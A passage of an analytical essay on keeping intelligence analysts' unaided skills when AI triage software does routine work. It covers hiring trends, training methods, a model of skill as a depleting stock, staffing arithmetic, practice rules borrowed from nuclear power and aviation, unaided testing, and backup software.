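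People seem to learn from explanations but not from finished answers, though this pattern could reflect the kind of person who asks for explanations. These researchers randomly assigned who got the assistant, but not how people used it. An agency could test this by limiting a random half of its trainees to asking for explanations, but it would have to enforce the rule. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter warnings in the second reduced this only to about 25%.

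### Are employers hiring fewer beginners?

This training only helps people who can get an entry-level job. Ide cites several studies that suggest AI has reduced junior hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found that firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment didn't change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found a 16% relative fall in early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI.

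Other economists disagree. Johnston and Makridis (2025) found that younger workers' employment and wages rose, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the study's data may not be detailed enough. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that chatbots were widely used but had little measurable effect on earnings.

Remote work could also explain part of any fall in entry-level hiring, since people can do many of the jobs most exposed to AI from home. Ide describes research by Emanuel and others (2026) at a large company, where younger engineers received more feedback and later wrote better code if they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues. An employer that finds it hard to train beginners remotely has less reason to hire them, with or without AI.

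The remote-work explanation fits intelligence agencies poorly, because analysts generally have to handle classified material in secure buildings. But agencies' hiring also depends on budgets and security clearances. If an agency installed triage software in the same year that its budget was cut, no one could tell from a fall in recruitment which was responsible. Comparing offices that received the software at different times under the same budget would give better evidence. Bacastow's warning about geospatial careers draws on press coverage of graduates in general, not on agencies' recruitment figures.

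### An AI tutor and a six-month practicum

Nobody designed routine work to train analysts, so a replacement designed for that purpose, such as an AI tutor, might teach better. Two CIA veterans discuss using AI to train junior analysts and give them feedback in *Is AI Actually Useful for Intelligence Analysis?*, a podcast episode from Intel at the Edge. An AI tutor could comment on every draft within seconds, which no supervisor has time to do.

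An AI tutor's comments would be more reliable on some points than others. Petersen treats some of a reviewer's checks as matters of right or wrong, such as whether a draft accurately reports what a source said. The tutor can check these against the documents. But the documents may not settle whether a launcher moved for an exercise or an attack, and the tutor can then only offer another opinion. If the agency uses the same model to draft its reports, trainees may also pick up the model's habits and become worse at catching its mistakes.

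Bacastow proposes a six-month practicum that would give students entry-level experience under close mentoring and start their security clearances. Government, companies and universities would run it together. He points to Moonshot Labs, NGA's unclassified centre in St. Louis, as a model.

Six months is long enough to show a trainee the 30,000 images estimated earlier, but mentors' time is harder to supply. If a senior analyst discusses ten images a day with each trainee, at five minutes an image, eight trainees take up almost seven hours of her day. An unclassified centre also can't offer intercepted messages or reports from human agents, so this kind of practicum would suit imagery analysts best.

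### Practice when the truth arrives late

Simulation deals with the lack of feedback more directly, because whoever writes the scenario knows the answer. It allows deliberate practice, in which a trainee works repeatedly on one weakness and gets prompt correction after each attempt. She could see several simulated preparations for an attack in a week, whereas the real traffic might contain one in ten years.

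But a scenario contains only the deceptions its author thought of, and trainees may come to expect every puzzle to have a neat solution. The surgical trainees who mastered the robot spent many hours on simulators and still needed live operations, and analysts would probably need real traffic too.

Archived traffic gives trainees real items to practice on, but someone has to decide which items were important. The agency already has the triage software's decision on every item. If it graded trainees against those decisions, they would gradually learn to miss the same items the software misses. In the running example, a trainee who found all 100 important items would be marked wrong on the ten that the software missed, and those are the items the agency most needs people to find.

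The answers therefore have to come from later events, or from experienced analysts who judge the items without seeing the software's decisions. Later events are an imperfect guide because they favour things that eventually became visible, such as a missile test, over things that stayed hidden. If an opponent prepared an attack and then called it off, the archive contains genuine warning signs but no attack. A trainee who warned of the attack would be marked wrong even though she reasoned well. Experienced analysts can credit her reasoning, though they will sometimes disagree with one another.

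Trainees can check their answers to some questions soon enough to learn from them. A trainee could estimate the chance that a unit will return to its barracks by Friday, then check on Friday. If she makes 100 such forecasts at 70% confidence, which takes about a year at two a week, the share that come true will show how well founded her confidence is, to within about nine percentage points. This practice may do little for her judgment of what a government will do over the next five years, because she could change jobs before learning whether even one such forecast was right.

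For those longer questions, the best available teachers are analysts who have followed a country for decades and can explain how they reached past judgments, including the wrong ones. An agency could record these explanations with the original evidence and use them as training cases. It would need to start soon, because at the invented agency nearly half of the people who learned to do the work by hand leave within ten years.

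## How much unaided skill an agency needs to keep

An agency that loses nearly half of its hand-trained analysts within ten years has to decide how many to replace. Bainbridge's final irony, that the most successful automation may need the most investment in training, is a reason to spend money on training replacements, but it doesn't establish how much to spend. In September 2026, Gan and Gan, an economist and a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offered a way to work this out. They treat unaided skill as a stock that shrinks unless someone replenishes it, and ask how much an organisation should hold in case its software fails.

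### Skill as a stock

In the model, people and an automated checker both look for one kind of error. For analysts this might be a claim in a drafted assessment that its sources don't support. The organisation starts each period with a stock of skill, *K*. It loses a share δ of that stock and adds an amount *u* through practice and training:

next period's skill = (1 − δ) × *K* + *u*

People practising by hand produce less than the software would. The checker sometimes fails, and failures tend to last. In the main example, a working checker has a 3% chance of failing in each period, and a failed one has an 88% chance of still being out of action in the next. The organisation chooses *u* to minimise the cost of practice and training plus the expected harm from missed errors.

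Gan and Gan measure skill in units of squared sensitivity, because independent sources of evidence add up in those units:

*d*′² = 0.25 + *K* + *G*

Here 0.25 is what people can manage without specialised training, and *G* is the checker's contribution, which drops to zero when the checker fails. If people wrongly report 5% of sound items, they catch a share Φ(*d*′ − 1.645) of the errors. The table shows what a third unit of skill is worth under this formula.

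| | Errors caught with *K* = 2 | Errors caught with *K* = 3 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 44.2% | 56.3% | 12.0 |
| Weak checker (*G* = 2.25) | 68.3% | 75.8% | 7.5 |
| Strong checker (*G* = 16) | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 |

With a strong checker, the third unit of skill is worth almost nothing until the checker fails. An organisation that minimises its expected costs therefore keeps less skill as its checker improves. This can happen without complacency, since the managers in the model foresee the loss and accept it.

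The result depends on people and software being substitutes. Some tools make an expert's interpretation more valuable, and an organisation that uses one might want to keep more skill. The result can also fail if the organisation tolerates very few false alarms and catches fewer than half of the errors.

### When the checker fails

Gan and Gan compare three organisations that differ only in how good their checker is. Each has settled into the level of practice that suits a long period without failures.

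| Checker | Skill kept | Errors caught while it works | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strongest checker has stopped routine practice and does only a little training. When the checker fails, the organisation's people catch 21.5% of errors, not far above the 12.6% that people without specialised training would catch. They recover most of the shortfall within ten periods because the organisation starts retraining at once.

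The strongest checker is still the best on average. Over a long run of working and failed periods, the organisation that uses it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. During failures alone, however, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other. Only the average would matter if the errors were misspelt place names, but the failure rate also matters when an opponent who knows that an agency's software is down could choose that moment to move missiles.

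People can recover some detection immediately, without extra training, by reporting more doubtful cases. If the organisation with the strongest checker lets its false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20%, its detection at the start of a failure rises from 21.5% to 50.6%. But among 9,600 mostly unimportant items a day, false reports would rise from about 480 to about 1,920, and checking the extra ones at a minute each would occupy three analysts.

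### Setting a minimum

An organisation could instead set a minimum level of unaided skill, such as the ability to catch at least half of the errors when the checker fails. With the strongest checker, this raises the model's cost per period by about 15%, from 0.701 to 0.807. That is still well below the 1.203 for an organisation with the middle checker, so better software can save enough to cover the cost of the practice it discourages. With a minimum, managers also don't have to estimate how often rare failures occur.

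Managers who bear only part of the harm have less reason to keep skill. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm keeps 0.57 units of skill instead of 2.46, and catches 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker first fails. An intelligence agency is probably in a similar position, because most of the people a missed attack would hurt don't work there. This is a good reason for someone outside the office that runs the software to set the minimum level of skill.

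All of these figures come from parameters that Gan and Gan chose for illustration. The figures make it plausible that better software leads to a worse failure, but an agency can't use them to estimate how much worse.

### Why 20 analysts may mean 28

Retraining also takes time. Suppose an agency receives 9,600 messages a day from missile units and wants its analysts to be able to read them all if its triage software fails. If each analyst can read 480 messages a day unaided, the agency needs 20 analysts with that skill. Each year it loses 10% of this capacity because people leave or fall out of practice, and a new trainee takes four years to become good enough to count toward the 20.

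If the agency has exactly 20 such analysts when it starts training more, it will have the equivalent of 18 after one year, 16.2 after two and 14.6 after three. To have at least 20 throughout, it must start with

20 ÷ 0.9³ = 27.4, or 28 people.

The power is three rather than four because the trainees are ready at the end of the fourth year. The table gives the starting number for other rates of loss and training times.

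| Ability lost each year | Two years to train | Four years | Six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22 | 24 | 26 |
| 10% | 23 | 28 | 34 |
| 20% | 25 | 40 | 62 |

Triage software is unlikely to be out of action for four years, and analysts would regain some skill by working without it. For a week's failure, 20 analysts are enough. The number 28 is more useful as the level at which an agency starts training more analysts. If it waits until it is down to 20, it will have too few for years, and the software could fail during that time.

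A steady supply of trainees removes the need for the extra eight analysts. If two trainees finish every year, they replace the 10% that a group of 20 loses annually. But the agency then needs about eight trainees at various stages, and a hiring freeze today would leave it short of analysts four years from now.

Counting analysts simplifies Gan and Gan's model because it treats each analyst as either able or unable to do the job. The stock in their model measures how well people judge an item. If twenty analysts each became somewhat worse at this, a staffing chart would still show twenty analysts.

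### Failures outside the model

The model assumes that the organisation knows when its checker has failed. If recall drops and nobody notices, managers have no reason to begin retraining. The organisation with the strongest checker would keep training at its usual low rate, and its people could still catch only 21.5% of errors after ten periods. They might catch even fewer in practice, because they would still trust the checker's output.

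The calculation also covers only one kind of error at a time. Twenty-eight analysts who can recognise a missile unit preparing to move may not be able to recognise a biological weapons programme. That skill needs a separate calculation, with its own minimum, rate of loss and training time.

The model fits drafted reports better than triage. In the model, people examine the same work whether or not the checker is running, but when triage software fails, analysts also face far more items than they could read. An agency should therefore first decide which traffic people must be able to read without software, as the invented agency did with its missile units. It may need no reserve for a long assessment that can wait a week.

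### Rules that already require practice

Regulations in nuclear power and aviation require some practice. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses* subpart requires power-reactor operators to do their job on at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming normal duties. Operators also take a practical test every year and rehearse listed emergencies, such as a loss of coolant, at the plant or on a simulator. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports in *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) that it is revising its regulations on operators' licences, so these rules may change.

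The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* section requires airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and landings within the previous 90 days, either in the type of aircraft they will fly or in a suitable simulator. A pilot who hasn't met this requirement must make three takeoffs and landings under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure.

Neither the shift requirement for reactor operators nor the landing rule for pilots ensures that people practise without automation. An operator can meet the shift requirement while automatic systems control much of the plant, and the landing rule doesn't require the pilot to fly by hand. A similar rule for analysts would achieve little if it counted days spent working through items the software had flagged. The reactor rehearsals are a better precedent because they include controlling equipment manually and dealing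 with a faulty automatic control system.

Encouraging people to practise is weaker still. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, urged them to give pilots more opportunities to fly manually. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots did so. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited had analysed their pilots' use of autopilot. One airline told pilots to restrict hand-flying to "low-threat" environments, although its managers said they rarely, if ever, flew in any.

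Pilots' accounts of how much they flew by hand were a poor guide to their skill. The auditors cite a study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Their average scores on different manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, where meeting the FAA's standards required a 4. An agency should therefore log how many unsorted items its analysts open instead of asking them how often they practise.

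Intelligence Community Directive 203, which contains the best-known US standards for intelligence analysis, sets standards for assessments, such as whether they describe their sources, express uncertainty properly and consider alternatives. An analyst could meet these standards with software doing much of the work, so a good review of her report is little evidence of what she can do alone. Individual agencies may have unpublished practice rules. The European Union's AI Act does require organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to competent people, but, as Gan and Gan point out, it doesn't specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security.

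### Testing analysts without the software

Gan and Gan suggest that organisations borrow three elements of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a periodic unaided test, and a supervised return for people who fall below the minimum. A yearly test for the 28 analysts at the invented agency could take two days.

On the first day, each analyst would sort 480 archived items, 40 of them important, without seeing the software's scores. An analyst who recognises 80% of the important items and wrongly reports 5% of the others has a sensitivity of about 2.5, but on a test of this length she could easily score anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0, so the test is too imprecise to detect one person's loss of skill over a year. Together, the 28 analysts would judge important items 1,120 times, which would give the agency about a four-in-five chance of detecting a five-percentage-point fall in their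 average recognition rate.

The second day would test whether analysts know where to look. Each would choose 480 items to read from a whole day of archived traffic, and her score would be the number of important items she found. Bainbridge warned that training people to recognise faults doesn't teach them to handle unknown ones or choose what to do next, and a test of recognition alone wouldn't measure those skills.

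The software has to be off when an agency tests its analysts' unaided skill. A pilot who evaluates other pilots for the FAA told the auditors that most turn on the autopilot as soon as they can during evaluations, to reduce the chance of a mistake. The auditors also cite a NASA study in which the emergency responses pilots had rehearsed in predictable training didn't necessarily carry over to less predictable conditions. Surprise tests with unfamiliar items would therefore be better evidence of analysts' skill than an exercise they had prepared for.

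The test would cost less than two weeks of the group's time each year if the agency spread it over the staff:

| Activity | Working days a year |
|---|---|
| 28 analysts take a two-day test | 56 |
| Three experienced analysts spend five days each judging the test items | 15 |
| Total | 71 |

That is about 30% of one analyst's working year. The agency would need two sets of items for the first day. Half the analysts could take each set in the first year and the other set in the second, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets wouldn't be mistaken for a loss of skill.

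The agency could give the software the same 480 items. If its recall is 90%, it should flag about 36 of the 40 important ones, but if its recall has fallen unnoticed to 70%, it would flag about 28. This test works only if the items are recent and the agency identified the important ones without relying on the software. Such items are scarce, so finding them may take more work than judging them.

Practice takes much more of analysts' time than testing. Seven eight-hour shifts a quarter come to 28 days a year, so giving 28 analysts that much unsorted work would take 784 analyst-days a year, or more than three full-time analysts. A power company loses little by requiring these shifts because they are part of running the plant, but an analyst finds far fewer important items in unsorted traffic than in the flagged queue. The reactor minimum may also be the wrong amount for analysts. Gan and Gan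 would base the amount on the detection an organisation needs, not on a fixed number of hours. If some analysts practised half as much and their scores did not fall, the agency could cut the other analysts' practice too.

### Would backup software be a better buy?

The agency could spend the same money on a second triage program from another company, running on separate servers. If the first program's server failed, the second could start sorting all 100,000 items within minutes, while 20 analysts could read fewer than a tenth of them. Analysts also take four years to train and may resign.

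Gan and Gan's model supports this argument. To catch 90% of errors without its checker, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the organisation with the middle checker would need 8.31 units of skill, but it has 2.46. A backup as good as that checker would contribute 6.25 units, leaving people to supply 2.06, so the organisation would meet the target without any extra practice.

But the calculation assumes that the backup's evidence is independent and that the backup keeps working when the first program fails. Those assumptions are reasonable if a server breaks, but much less so if an opponent changes its slang. Suppose the missile units' 9,600 messages normally include 30 important ones, and after a change in slang both programs flag only 10 of them. Twenty analysts who read all the messages and recognise 80% of the important ones would find 24. If the new slang also cut their recognition rate to 30%,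 they would find nine, and the agency would have gained nothing by keeping them in practice.

For ordinary breakdowns, a backup program is probably a better purchase than a reserve of analysts who can work unaided. The case for the reserve is strongest for traffic where both programs could fail together and a missed warning would do great harm, provided that tests show people can still read that traffic. The agency should decide the size of the reserve before it buys the backup, because managers will see even less value in paying for manual practice once a second program is running.
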